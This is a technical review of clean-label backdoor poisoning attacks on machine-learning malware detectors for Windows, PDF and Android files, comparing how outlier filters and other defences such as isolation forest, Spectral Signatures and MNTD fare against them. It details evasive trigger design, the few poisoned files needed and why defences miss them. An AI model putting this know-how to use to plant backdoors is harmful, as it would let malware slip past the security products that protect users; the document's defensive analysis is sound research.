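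Isolation forest also does badly when the trigger is a small part of a long feature vector. If a trigger changes ten of 2,381 features, a random cut uses one of the ten about 0.4% of the time, and a path of eight cuts has only a 3% chance of including any of them. If the defender keeps just 32 features, including all ten, the chance rises to 95%. These figures assume that every feature varies in the sample. Severi and colleagues found that isolation forest detected only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files when it used all the features.

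That result seems to conflict with the literature on isolation forest. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, the inventors' journal paper, reports that the method works well even with many irrelevant features. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, a survey by Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), lists this as one of its advantages. The likely explanation is that an ordinary anomaly, such as a failing machine, can be odd in many ways, so a random cut has a fair chance of finding one, whereas a poisoned file is a normal program except for its trigger.

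Keeping only the most important features works if the attacker used them. Severi and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender knows the attacker will target the most relevant features. PIDForest avoids this assumption by choosing cuts that divide the data into very crowded and very sparse regions, so it is less likely to cut on uninformative features. It did best on 6 of 12 general anomaly detection benchmarks, but finding poisoned goodware is a different problem.

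Even with well-chosen features, clean files can take up some of the filter's limited number of removals. Files in a malware family share code, but goodware has no common author or purpose. It includes installers that contain whole videos, drivers that import only three functions, and programs written for one office in a rarely used language. Many features of Windows files are sizes and counts, so a single enormous file can stretch a feature's range until most random cuts separate that file from all the others. Files like these are both rare and extreme, so a filter may remove them before poisoned files that are neither.

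Suppose 3,000 of the company's 89,900 clean files are easier to isolate than any of the 100 poisoned ones. The filter removes only the 1,800 files that are easiest to isolate, so it misses every poisoned file, even though they all rank in the top 3.5%.

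## How well do outlier filters catch a backdoor that protects all malware?

Severi and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures, HDBSCAN and isolation forest on the same poisoned training sets. Isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files in four of its six tests, but only about 200 in each of the other two. Its success depended on how the attacker chose the trigger's values.

### Three attacks on two models

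The experiments used the first version of EMBER, which describes each file with 2,351 numbers. Half of the training set was goodware, and the 6,000 poisoned files made up 1% of the full set. The targets were LightGBM, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees (100 here), and a neural network with four layers. Before the attack, LightGBM wrongly flagged 1.1% of goodware and missed 1.7% of malware, and the neural network did slightly better on both counts.

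For the filter tests, the trigger could use only features that an attacker can change in a real Windows program. This rules out most of EMBER's features, because all but 35 come from hashing, and it is very hard to edit a file so that a hashed feature takes a chosen value. Severi and colleagues also dropped the features among the 35 that depend on one another, which left 17 that their editing tool could set in arbitrary programs.

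They compared three ways of choosing the trigger's values. The rare-value attack gives each feature a value that very few files have. The neutral-value attack prefers more common values, provided they give the classifier little evidence about whether a file is malicious. Both choose each value independently, so usually no real program has the resulting combination. Once the trigger included three or four features, it no longer matched any file in the training data.

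The third attack, called "Combined" in the paper and the blended attack here, copies a combination of values that already occurs in goodware. Even with triggers of up to 32 features, hundreds or thousands of clean Windows files already contained the whole pattern. A poisoned file has the same trigger values as those clean files, so a filter can tell them apart only by the remaining features, which the attacker hasn't changed and which come from an ordinary harmless program.

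### What the filters removed

Each cell below shows how many of the 6,000 poisoned files and how many of the roughly 300,000 goodware files the filter removed, along with the lift over random removal calculated from those two counts.

| Model and attack | HDBSCAN | Spectral Signatures | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare-value | 3,825 / 102,251 / 1.9 | 962 / 45,000 / 1.1 | 6,000 / 11,184 / 27 |
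| LightGBM, neutral-value | 3,372 / 93,430 / 1.8 | 961 / 44,999 / 1.1 | 6,000 / 11,480 / 26 |
| LightGBM, blended | 1,607 / 115,282 / 0.7 | 328 / 45,000 / 0.4 | 204 / 8,927 / 1.1 |
| Neural network, rare-value | 3,075 / 137,597 / 1.1 | 906 / 45,000 / 1.0 | 6,000 / 14,512 / 21 |
| Neural network, neutral-value | 2,499 / 125,460 / 1.0 | 906 / 45,000 / 1.0 | 6,000 / 15,362 / 20 |
| Neural network, blended | 1,610 / 120,401 / 0.7 | 904 / 45,000 / 1.0 | 175 / 13,289 / 0.7 |

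Isolation forest caught every poisoned file in the two attacks with independently chosen values, but it also removed between 3.7% and 5.1% of the goodware. It ran with its default settings, which don't require an estimate of how many files are poisoned.

The filters may have removed fewer clean files than reported. Spectral Signatures discards a fixed share of the benign class, so it should remove fewer clean files when it removes more poisoned ones. Yet its reported count of removed goodware is 45,000 in five tests and 44,999 in the sixth, while the number of poisoned files ranges from 328 to 962. The goodware counts may therefore include the poisoned files. If so, isolation forest removed only about 5,200 to 9,400 clean files in its four successful tests, and its lift was between about 31 and 57. The results for the blended attack would barely change.

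HDBSCAN found 64% of the poisoned files from the rare-value attack on LightGBM, but it also discarded 34% of the goodware. Its lift was 1.9, and the maximum for a filter that discards that much is 2.9, so it did pick up a real signal. Still, few companies could accept losing a third of their goodware, and 2,175 poisoned files remained in the training data. In separate tests where the attacker could set any 16 features, 1,500 poisoned files were enough for each of the three attacks to get more than 95% of triggered malware past LightGBM.

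Spectral Signatures performed close to random even against the rare-value attack, although its removal budget allowed a lift of up to 6.7. The poisoned files evidently did not stand out along the direction in which goodware varied most.

No filter did clearly better than chance against the blended attack. On LightGBM, isolation forest found 204 poisoned files (3.4%) and lost 3.0% of the goodware. Random removal at that rate would have found about 179. Spectral Signatures found 328 poisoned files (5.5%) and lost 15% of the goodware, while HDBSCAN found 1,607 (27%) and lost 38%. Both did worse than random removal at the same rates, which would have found about 900 and 2,300. On the neural network, isolation forest also did worse than random, finding 175 poisoned files against an expected 266.

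Lifts below 1 probably occur because the blended trigger makes a file more ordinary. It replaces any unusual values in the features it changes with a combination that many other programs share. An outlier filter is then more likely to discard clean files that still have unusual values. With LightGBM, HDBSCAN filtering raised the poisoned share of the benign training class from about 2.0% to 2.3%, because it removed a larger fraction of the goodware than of the poison.

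### Whether the backdoor survived

Severi and colleagues also retrained the models on the filtered data. The table converts their accuracy figures to attack success rates:

| Model and attack | No filter | HDBSCAN | Spectral Signatures | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare-value | 41% | 26% | 29% | 0.8% |
| LightGBM, neutral-value | 44% | 29% | 33% | 0.8% |
| LightGBM, blended | 17% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
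| Neural network, rare-value | 59% | 65% | 36% | 0.01% |
| Neural network, neutral-value | 17% | 41% | 14% | 0.01% |
| Neural network, blended | 15% | 11% | 3% | 20% |

The backdoor was gone wherever isolation forest removed every poisoned file. Most of the other changes in attack success rate are hard to interpret. In the neural network's neutral-value test, HDBSCAN removed 42% of the poisoned files, and the attack success rate rose from 17% to 41%. In the neural network's blended test, Spectral Signatures removed no more poison than random deletion would have, yet the rate fell from 15% to 3%.

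It's unlikely that Spectral Signatures defeated the blended attack by removing 904 of 6,000 poisoned files. Losing 45,000 particular goodware files may have changed the model, or the result may vary from one training run to the next. Either way, a fall of 12 percentage points in this table is weak evidence that a filter works. The fall from 59% to 0.01% is much stronger evidence, because all the poison was removed and the same pattern appeared in all four tests.

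### What the defender had to know

Severi and colleagues ran all three filters on only the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. When isolation forest ran on all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files, so its successes depended on picking the right features.

One requirement for choosing those features was trustworthy data. The experimenters set aside 120,000 files known to be unpoisoned, 20% of the training set, and trained a separate model on them. They then ranked the features using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions. A security company may well have vetted files, but 120,000 is 20 times the number of poisoned files in the experiment, and a ranking based on fewer files might be less reliable.

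The second was that the defender correctly assumed the trigger would use important features. In these tests it largely had to, because many of the 35 unhashed features were among the 20 most influential for each model. An attacker limited to editable features was therefore working in the part of the vector that the filter examined. The test shows how well isolation forest works when the defender examines roughly the right features.

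Severi and colleagues first tried checking incoming goodware with a clean model. If the model suddenly starts to misclassify these files, someone may be adding triggers to them. They concluded that this signal could not separate poisoned files from legitimate ones, particularly when the attack was stealthy. In the independent attacks, a clean neural network often failed almost completely to recognise the poisoned files as goodware when the attacker could change any feature. With the blended attack, however, the difference in accuracy averaged about 0.3%.

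Isolation forest was also run on the full feature sets of two other collections. It found 12.5% of the poisoned files in Contagio, a collection of 10,000 PDF files with 135 features each, and none in Drebin, the Android collection with about 545,000 features. This difference makes sense if irrelevant features weaken the filter. The triggers had 30 features, 22% of the vector in Contagio and less than 0.01% in Drebin, so random cuts were far more likely to hit a trigger feature in the PDFs.

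However, these two figures don't isolate the effect of the feature set, because the attacks on Contagio and Drebin were blended, and blended attacks escaped isolation forest on EMBER even after the reduction to 32 features. It's also impossible to tell whether 12.5% was better than chance without knowing how many clean files were removed. The strongest evidence for reducing the features is still the jump from about 1% to 100% on EMBER, which applies only to triggers with independently chosen values.

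### Were the other two filters unfairly handicapped?

This may be a poor test of Spectral Signatures and the HDBSCAN filter, because the original methods work on a neural network's internal representation rather than on feature values.

A later experiment weakens that objection. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues applied Spectral Signatures to the internal representation of a neural network that detects botnet traffic. With 714 poisoned samples (0.5% of the data), the filter discarded 1,000 samples, of which 4.8 were poisoned on average. With 7,152 (5%), 54.4 of the 1,000 were poisoned. Discarding 1,000 samples at random from the whole training set would remove about 5 and 50 poisoned ones, so the lift was close to 1 both times. The researchers also tried Activation Clustering at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%.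 It never identified the poison and instead picked out groups of 20 to 100 samples.

They suggest that small, fully connected networks produce representations with a different structure from those of the image networks for which the filters were invented. The result comes from network traffic rather than Windows programs, so it doesn't prove that the original methods would fail on malware. But it shows that applying a filter to a learned representation instead of raw features is not enough by itself to catch a backdoor, even when one sample in 20 is poisoned.

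### The price of blending in

The blended attack avoided the filters but was weak. Even without a filter, LightGBM caught 83% of the triggered malware, compared with 59% for the rare-value attack and 56% for the neutral-value attack. Utomo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they reran the three attacks on a later version of EMBER.

Isolation forest reverses the ranking. After filtering, the blended attack still got 16% of triggered malware past LightGBM, and the other two got less than 1% past it. A 16% success rate is low for an attack that poisons 6,000 files, but it may be enough for an attacker who can release many variants of a program.

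The weakness also seems to come more from the restriction to 17 features than from blending itself. When the attacker could change any feature, LightGBM caught 24% of triggered malware with an eight-feature blended trigger and less than 0.1% with a 16-feature one. Blending was the strongest of the three methods against the neural network at that trigger size. The model caught 11% of triggered malware, compared with 34% and 37% for the other two methods. These attacks changed numbers in a vector, and most of the changes would be impractical in a real file. Severi and colleagues did not report how the filters performed against these stronger versions.

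The PDF and Android experiments are more worrying because the attacker could use only features that can be changed in real files. With 1.5% of the training set poisoned, the blended attack let about 79% of triggered PDF malware evade the classifier, though results varied widely between runs. On Android, 57% of triggered malware evaded it with 2% poisoned. A blended attack can therefore still be strong, but how much blending weakens it depends on the file type, the model and the features available to the attacker.

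An attacker could also make up for the weakness of a stealthier attack by poisoning more files. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 2% of the whole training set brought the 17-feature attacks on LightGBM to about the strength that unrestricted attacks had at 1%. The attacker would then have to get 12,000 altered programs into the company's data, which might make the attack easier for other kinds of defence to detect. Yang and colleagues found that MNTD, which examines the finished model instead of the training files, could detect the stealthiest version of the attack even at the usual poisoning rate, with an AUC of 0.919.

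## What happens when only tens or hundreds of samples are poisoned?

Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 files in their filter tests. Tian and colleagues poisoned only 30 to plant a stronger backdoor in a classifier for the same Windows dataset. The HDBSCAN filter required at least 3,000 files per cluster, so those 30 could not have formed their own. Even a filter that misses only a few of them may fail to stop the backdoor.

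### Thirty files in 300,000

The target was a neural network trained on 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious files from EMBER. In the unrestricted version of the attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model and can set any value in a feature vector. With 30 poisoned files (0.01% of the benign class), the network detected 0.2% of malware carrying a four-feature trigger and 0.01% of malware carrying a 16-feature trigger. It had detected all of this malware before the poisoning. Its accuracy on clean files stayed at about 99.3%.

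The Android target was a network trained on 120,000 benign and 100,000 malicious apps, with the Drebin features reduced to 1,507. Ten poisoned apps, again 0.01% of the benign class, reduced detection of triggered malware to 0.5% when the trigger had 32 features, but only to 53% when it had four. Yes/no features leave less room for unusual values, so the attacker needs more features in the trigger. With 100 poisoned apps, detection of malware carrying a four-feature trigger fell to 7.5%.

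Tian and colleagues report that one poisoned sample is needed for EMBER and ten for Drebin. The EMBER figure comes from a separate experiment with 16-feature triggers, in which a single poisoned file could reduce detection to 0%.

These results hold when the attacker is realistically constrained. When Tian and colleagues allowed only features that an attacker can control in real files, and built the poison from data outside the training set, 30 Windows files still cut detection to 0.018% and 100 Android apps cut it to 0.045%. They also altered 100 real harmless Windows programs. Of these, 88 still worked in a sandbox, and the four antivirus products they tried labelled the altered programs benign.

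### Why so few can be enough

A network learns little from a poisoned file that is already easy to recognise as goodware. If the file looks unlike most goodware, the network tends to misclassify it, and can easily correct the error by learning to associate the trigger with goodware.

The trigger also has to lie in a sparse region of feature space, meaning a range of values that hardly any unpoisoned file has. Suppose 5,000 unpoisoned malicious files had the trigger's values. A network that learned to classify files with those values as goodware, in order to fit 30 poisoned files, would misclassify the 5,000. If no unpoisoned file has the values, the network can fit the poisoned files without losing accuracy on the others. The 30 poisoned files are then the only training data in that region, whether the rest of the training set has 6,000 files or 600,000.

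EMBER has many such regions. A feature that counts something can run into the tens of thousands, although nearly all files have low values.

The attack's strength depended heavily on which goodware was poisoned. Tian and colleagues reran the rare-value attack of Severi and colleagues with 30 files and 16 features. The network detected 42% of triggered malware when the poisoned programs were those numerically closest to particular malicious files, but only 3% when they were programs that fitted the benign class poorly. Adding more files could even weaken the backdoor if they were badly chosen, so the poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

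The attack, which Tian and colleagues designed on a neural network, was much weaker when transferred to LightGBM, the tree-based model, even with 300 to 6,000 poisoned files. They attribute this to the way tree models build if-then rules. On PDF files, the new triggers also lost their advantage over older ones when the target was a random forest, another tree-based model. The attack did transfer well to a linear support vector machine trained on the Android data.

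Tree models are still vulnerable, though. The triggers that Utomo and colleagues designed for LightGBM itself worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, but nobody has shown that 30 files are enough to backdoor such a model.

### Eight defences

Tian and colleagues tried eight defences against the realistic versions of the attack, with 30 poisoned Windows files and 100 poisoned Android apps. The table covers the six that filter the data or change the training. Each cell gives the EMBER (Windows) result, then the Drebin (Android) result.

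| Defence | Clean accuracy | Triggered malware detected | Poisoned samples removed | Goodware removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% / 98.3% | 0.02% / 0.05% | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 99.3% / 98.3% | 0.02% / 0.05% | 0 / 0 | 6,839 / 500 |
| Activation Clustering | 98.9% / 98.3% | 0.01% / 0.04% | 2 / 0 | 39,343 / 6 |
| Autoencoder | 98.0% / 96.7% | 2.2% / 45% | – | – |
| DP-SGD | 86% / 91–92% | 96–100% / 94–97% | – | – |
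| Neuron pruning | 99.1% / 97.9% | 0.02% / 0.8% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 98.7% / 97.9% | 0.01% / 0.05% | – | – |

Isolation forest, with its default settings, removed 2.3% of the Windows goodware and none of the poison. Activation Clustering removed two of the 30 poisoned files and 13% of the goodware, a lift of about 0.5, although the paper's text says it found no poisoned files. Its failure is unsurprising at this poisoning rate. By the k-means arithmetic given earlier, poisoned files that make up 0.01% of a class would have to lie about 80 standard deviations from the clean ones before the algorithm would separate them.

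The autoencoder compresses each file's features into 64 numbers and then rebuilds them, which is meant to remove the trigger. On Android, between 29% and 92% of triggered malware was detected, depending on the trigger, but on Windows the defence failed every time.

DP-SGD limits how far any one training sample can move the model and adds random noise to each training step. This should work well against an attack that uses very few samples, and it did disable the backdoor. But the share of clean Windows files that the network misclassified rose from 0.7% to about 14%, which is far too high for an antivirus product. Tian and colleagues suspect that DP-SGD did poorly on EMBER because the dataset has wide value ranges and many sparse regions.

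Neuron pruning removes the neurons that react most strongly to small disturbances, and adversarial training teaches the network to resist small changes in its inputs. Neither defence helped. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adversarial training doesn't protect against backdoors.

The remaining two defences examine the trained model. One of them, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It returned 37 features for the Windows model and four for the Android one, but none belonged to the real 16-feature triggers.

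MNTD did better on Windows (84%) than on Android (53%). These figures are labelled accuracies in the paper's text but AUCs in its results table. If the table is right, they can be compared with the AUCs that Yang and colleagues report for the same method. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap between Windows and Android to the number of features an attacker might use. MNTD learns from example backdoors that the defender plants, and 35 editable Windows features are much easier to cover than more than 900 Android ones. The defender also had to train 4,608 models to use MNTD.

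Tian and colleagues speculate, as a general explanation, that most of these methods were built for images, whose values have a fixed range and an orderly structure, or for attacks that use false labels.

### Removing the sparse regions

If sparse regions make the attack possible, a defender can try to remove them before training, which Tian and colleagues call subspace compression. For each Windows feature, they clipped extreme values to a fixed limit, and they divided the features with the most distinct values into 100 segments. They then merged any segment with too few files into a neighbour with a similar mix of malware and goodware. A minimum segment size of 8% of the data worked best. Android's features are yes/no, so they could only drop the rare ones, and they kept the 968 that occurred in at least 1% of apps.

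Compression did little harm to the Windows classifier. Clean accuracy was 99.2%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.48% to 0.74%. A few dozen poisoned files no longer produced a backdoor, even though the attacker knew about the compression and had compressed data. With 2,000 poisoned files, the network still detected 41% of triggered malware. Compression helped only modestly on Android, where the classifier detected 4% of triggered malware with 300 poisoned apps.

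Tian and colleagues then repeated six of the defences on compressed data, with 2,000 poisoned Windows files and 300 poisoned Android apps:

| Defence after compression | Clean accuracy | Triggered malware detected | Poisoned samples removed | Goodware removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% / 98.2% | 41% / 4% | – | – |
| Isolation forest | 88.1% / 97.7% | 96% / 14% | 1,862 / 53 | 206,043 / 5,271 |
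| Activation Clustering | 99.1% / 98.3% | 54% / 0.04% | 6 / 63 | 14,878 / 56,055 |
| Autoencoder | 97.7% / 97.2% | 90% / 76% | – | – |
| DP-SGD | 81–82% / 92% | 97–100% / 93–96% | – | – |
| Neuron pruning | 98.9% / 96.7% | 57% / 3% | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse, then retraining | 98.7% / 98.0% | 97% / 97% | – | – |

(The accuracy figures for Activation Clustering on Android are identical to those from the uncompressed test, so they may be a copying error. For the autoencoder on Windows, the paper's text has 95% where its table has 90%.)

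Neural Cleanse improved the most. It now identified six of the 16 Windows trigger features, with three false positives, and five of the Android ones, with two. Tian and colleagues put the recovered features into known malware and trained the model a little further, which removed the backdoor almost completely. This took 60,000 clean files for Windows and 20,000 for Android. The autoencoder also became useful on both datasets. DP-SGD kept working, but with an even greater downside on Windows.

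Isolation forest's 93% recall on Windows is misleading because the filter removed 69% of the goodware to reach it. Its lift was therefore only about 1.4, and the model's accuracy fell to 88%. A network trained without two-thirds of the goodware probably labels more files as malware, which would raise the detection of triggered malware even if the backdoor remained. On Android the filter's lift was higher, about 4, but it found only 53 of the 300 poisoned apps.

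### Why did isolation forest miss rare values?

Tian and colleagues built their triggers from rare values. Isolation forest caught triggers of this kind every time in Severi and colleagues' tests, but it found none of Tian and colleagues' 30 poisoned files.

The most likely reason is the number of features. Severi and colleagues reduced the data to 32 important features before running the filter, while Tian and colleagues report using default settings and don't mention reducing the features. With all 2,351 features, eight random cuts have only about a 5% chance of using any of the 16 features in a trigger. Results from Utomo and colleagues support this explanation. With 32 selected features and a poisoning rate of 1%, the filter removed all of the rare-value poison from both of their Windows datasets.

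The small number of poisoned files is a less convincing explanation, because fewer poisoned files means less masking. If the defender ran the defence on EMBER's 35 editable features, 16 of which the realistic trigger used, it might well find most of the 30 poisoned files. No one has published that test. Tian and colleagues also didn't try Spectral Signatures or HDBSCAN, and Utomo and colleagues didn't test filters at poisoning rates below 1%, which means at least 600 files.

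Selecting features would be harder on Android. Tian and colleagues found that, even after the poisoning, their trigger features were not among the 100 features most strongly associated with goodware. A feature that almost no app has can have little influence on a clean model, so a defender who kept only that model's influential features would probably discard the trigger before the filter ran.

### Choosing or making malware-like goodware

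Later work has concentrated on which goodware to poison. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Benignware Are Alike*, proposed using goodware that resembles malware, for much the same reason that Tian and colleagues used programs unlike other goodware. Utomo and colleagues tested a version of this idea on LightGBM with 1% of the data poisoned. Choosing goodware this way instead of at random raised the ASR of the rare-value attack from 78% to 98% on the 2018 version of EMBER, and from 16% to 99% on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. The ASR of the blended attack rose from 47% to 87% on the first dataset and from 7% to 72% on the second.

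Isolation forest removed all the rare-value poison and at most 2.6% of the blended poison, whichever programs the attacker chose. Its detections evidently depend much more on the trigger's values than on the program that carries them. An attacker can therefore make a hard-to-find trigger far more effective by choosing better goodware, with almost no added risk of detection by this filter.

Malware-like goodware may be scarce, and an attacker must know how the classifier represents files to select it. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by altering harmless programs until a detector scored them as malware-like, and then adding the trigger. They attacked MalConv and MalConvGCG, neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of prepared features. They updated each network on 32,000 files, so the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, meant 320 files.

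At that rate, the average ASR against MalConv over five runs was 73% for one variant of the method and 65% for the other, compared with 5% for the trigger alone. The standard deviations were large, at about 20 percentage points. The paper's text gives a figure of more than 90%, which matches some individual runs but not these averages. MalConvGCG was much more resistant, with an ASR of about 14%, compared with 10% for the trigger alone. But when Xin and colleagues combined the method with a more elaborate trigger, the ASR against MalConvGCG was 99%.

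A poisoned program that looks like malware might not be labelled benign. Xin and colleagues sent VirusTotal 100 poisoned programs from each variant, and five or more scanners flagged only 1% of them. The average was about half a detection per file. A company that followed Joyce and colleagues in accepting only files with no detections would exclude some poison that a looser rule lets in.

None of the three defences in the study stopped the attack while keeping the classifier usable. STRIP missed every triggered input when it was set to reject 5% of clean ones. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean files seldom activate, lowered the attack success rate against MalConv only from 95% to 89%. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the samples that a network learns fastest, on the assumption that triggers are easy to learn. Set to isolate 1% of the training samples, it caught none of the 320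 poisoned files in one test and eight in the other, where random selection would have caught about three. Clean accuracy then fell to 56% in the first test and 50%, no better than chance, in the second. Xin and colleagues did not test an outlier filter.

### Byte-level networks and simple triggers

Raw-byte networks had looked much safer. In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* (2023), D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues added a fixed, random string of bytes to harmless programs and used them to update two such networks, MalConv and AvastNet. MalConv hardly learned the trigger. At most 8.5% of triggered malware got through, with 30% of the training set poisoned, and a MalConv updated on clean data missed 4% of malware anyway. AvastNet was more vulnerable, but at most 39% of triggered malware got through, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Retraining on a small clean dataset removed these backdoors.

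D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that the networks' pooling layers, which keep only the strongest signals from each file, discard the trigger before it can influence the result. This fits the argument about sparse regions, because EMBER and Drebin give every rare value its own place in the vector, while a byte-level network must first learn to detect a pattern. Xin and colleagues' weak results for the trigger alone are also consistent with this explanation.

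The protection disappeared when D'Onghia and colleagues defined the trigger by the network's internal response instead of fixed bytes. An attacker with full knowledge of the model needed only 32 poisoned files for all 4,000 triggered test files to evade MalConv. An attacker who knew only the model's design reached 32% evasion with 9% of the training data poisoned. One who also knew a fifth of the original training data reached 38% evasion with 3% poisoned. Neither STRIP nor MNTD reliably detected the strong version of the attack. Attacks with a few dozen poisoned files therefore work against byte-level networks too, but so far only for an attacker who has the model.

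### How much recall is enough?

When a backdoor works even if only a few poisoned files get past the filter, the recall the filter needs depends on how many the attacker submits. The table uses the smallest numbers of poisoned files that worked for Tian and colleagues. For LightGBM, it uses the 1,500 files with which Severi and colleagues got more than 95% of triggered malware past the classifier in their unrestricted attacks.

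| Target | Poisoned files submitted | Survivors known to be enough | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER network | 30 | 1 | 100% |
| Drebin network | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Drebin network | 1,000 | 10 | 99.1% |
| LightGBM on EMBER | 6,000 | 1,500 | at least 75% |

The family-selective attacks of Yang and colleagues also use a hundred apps by default, as in the second row, but their triggers are different and may need more of the poisoned apps to survive. The requirement for LightGBM could be much higher than 75%, because fewer surviving apps might also have been enough.

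High average recall gives less protection than it seems to. If a filter caught each poisoned file independently with a probability of 90%, it would catch all 30 only 4% of the time. At 99%, it would catch all 30 about 74% of the time. In practice, files with the same trigger tend to be caught or missed together, as they were when Severi and colleagues tested isolation forest. This helps a defender only if their filter recognises the trigger.

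Removing nearly all the poison may not be enough. On the 2018 version of EMBER, with malware-like goodware, isolation forest removed an average of 99.7% of the poison from Severi and colleagues' neutral-value attack, leaving two to four poisoned files. The LightGBM model in that test would probably ignore so few, but Tian and colleagues needed only one in their attack on a neural network.

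## How well are family-selective backdoors detected?

The tests described so far all used universal backdoors. Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that Yang and colleagues designed for Android classifiers, protects a single malware family. They ran four detectors against it, and none worked reliably. It is harder to say whether selectivity was the reason, because the selective backdoors also differed from the universal ones in other ways, including the number of poisoned apps.

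### Three conditions

The attack's name refers to two pieces that have to fit together. One is the trigger, and the other is the set of features that members of a family already share. The backdoored model should change its verdict only when an app has both. This gives three conditions for success:

- Malware from the protected family passes as benign once it has the trigger.
- The model still catches malware from other families when it has the same trigger.
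- Goodware with the trigger still counts as benign.

The goodware condition is easy to meet because the poisoned training apps are goodware with the trigger and the label "benign". In the tests on ten Android families, the model misclassified at most 0.14% of triggered goodware. The condition on other families, which makes the backdoor selective, is much harder to meet.

Yang and colleagues used 149,534 apps that had appeared between January 2015 and October 2016. They counted an app as goodware if no VirusTotal scanner flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three. The dataset contained 134,759 goodware apps and 14,775 malware apps. The malware came from 400 families, and the 13 largest supplied 80% of it.

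Two-thirds of the apps went into the training set. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer that used 10,000 of Drebin's yes/no features. By default, the attacker poisoned 100 harmless apps, or 0.1% of the training set. In the main tests, the attacker knew the training data and the network's design.

### How selective was it?

The researchers first tested the attack in feature space, where the attacker can switch on any feature. They then built triggers into working apps, where adding a feature means adding code that usually brings other features with it. The table gives the ASR on the protected family and on all other malware, with families ordered by the size of the trigger in working apps.

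| Protected family | Apps in family | Feature space: own / others | Working apps: own / others | Trigger features in working apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adwo | 60 | 81.0% / 28.2% | 97.0% / 90.8% | 147 |
| Youmi | 65 | 80.0% / 47.6% | 92.6% / 87.5% | 98 |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% / 12.3% | 100% / 99.2% | 80 |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8% / 41.2% | 99.8% / 91.9% | 73 |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% / 66.3% | 88.9% / 62.8% | 66 |
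| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% / 50.0% | 92.0% / 41.8% | 53 |
| Anydown | 188 | 95.9% / 14.0% | 69.3% / 28.5% | 32 |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% / 23.4% | 92.5% / 13.3% | 31 |
| Plankton | 34 | 97.7% / 18.3% | 88.2% / 3.6% | 6 |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% / 8.7% | 79.1% / 4.1% | 6 |

In feature space, the Mobisec trigger worked on 97.9% of Mobisec malware and 23.4% of other malware, so it was clearly selective. The Cussul trigger was closer to a universal backdoor, working on 91.6% of Cussul malware and 66.3% of other malware. Cussul apps have much in common with malware in general. When Yang and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to separate each of four families from the rest, the error was 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0010 or less for Mobisec and Leadbolt. An attacker whose malware resembles other malware will struggle to build a trigger that protects only their own.

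Four of the ten backdoors lost their selectivity in working apps. The Airpush trigger's attack success rate (ASR) on other malware rose from 12.3% to 99.2%. The extra features are probably the cause, since ASR on other families rises with trigger size (rank correlation 0.9 in the table). The researchers recovered some selectivity for Adwo and Youmi with new triggers that lowered ASR on other malware to 59% and 55%, but these triggers also protected their own families less well.

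A trigger can also get malware past a model that was never poisoned, which makes results for large triggers harder to interpret. A search described below found combinations of about 21 features that evaded clean models almost every time, so an 80-feature trigger might succeed partly because its features look harmless. The published results don't show how the clean model classifies malware carrying the same triggers, so this effect can't be separated from that of the poisoning. A poisoning detector couldn't be expected to find whatever part of the success came from the features alone.

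The attack also becomes less selective when the attacker has to guess what model the company uses. Yang and colleagues designed triggers on a neural network and used them against a linear support vector machine (SVM). With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, the Leadbolt trigger worked on only 20% of its family. At 0.5%, it worked on 76% of the family but also on 46% of other malware. In their supplementary tests on a linear model built to resist evasion, with 5% of the training set poisoned, triggers worked on 88% to 98% of malware in the protected families and 62% to 72% of other malware. The strong selectivity seen with 100 poisoned apps therefore applies mostly to well-informed attackers.

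Already knowing the family doesn't help a defender much. When the training set included about two-thirds of the protected family's apps, correctly labelled as malware, the attack success rate on that family was still at least 88%. Triggers designed using apps from 2015 and 2016 also got 48% to 89% of variants from 2017 to 2020 past the original classifier, depending on the family.

The backdoors were less selective on Windows. Yang and colleagues repeated the feature-space attack on 134,435 Windows programs, and the triggers for ten families also worked on 31% to 97% of malware from other families. Adjusting the attack for the four worst families lowered their rates to between 27% and 64%. They did not run detectors on these backdoors, so all the detection results for Jigsaw Puzzle come from Android.

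### MNTD: a classifier for classifiers

MNTD was the strongest of the four detectors. It learns from thousands of small "shadow models", half of them clean and half backdoored by the defender with random triggers. An optional step called query tuning adjusts the test queries during training so that the responses of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible.

The random triggers are meant to help MNTD learn what backdoors have in common, so that it can recognise one with an unfamiliar trigger. Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 shadow models of each kind, using settings that MNTD's developers suggested.

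For comparison, a simple universal backdoor got 99.98% of triggered malware past the classifier. Its trigger consisted of the 10 to 20 features most typical of goodware.

| Backdoor (feature space) | ASR on other families | AUC without query tuning | AUC with query tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | – | 0.836 | 0.960 |
| Mobisec | 23.4% | 0.544 | 0.518 |
| Leadbolt | 8.7% | 0.557 | 0.545 |
| Tencentprotect | 50.0% | 0.508 | 0.533 |

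With 256 test models of each kind, an AUC can easily be 0.05 away from 0.5 by luck, so MNTD with query tuning did no better than chance against any of the three selective backdoors.

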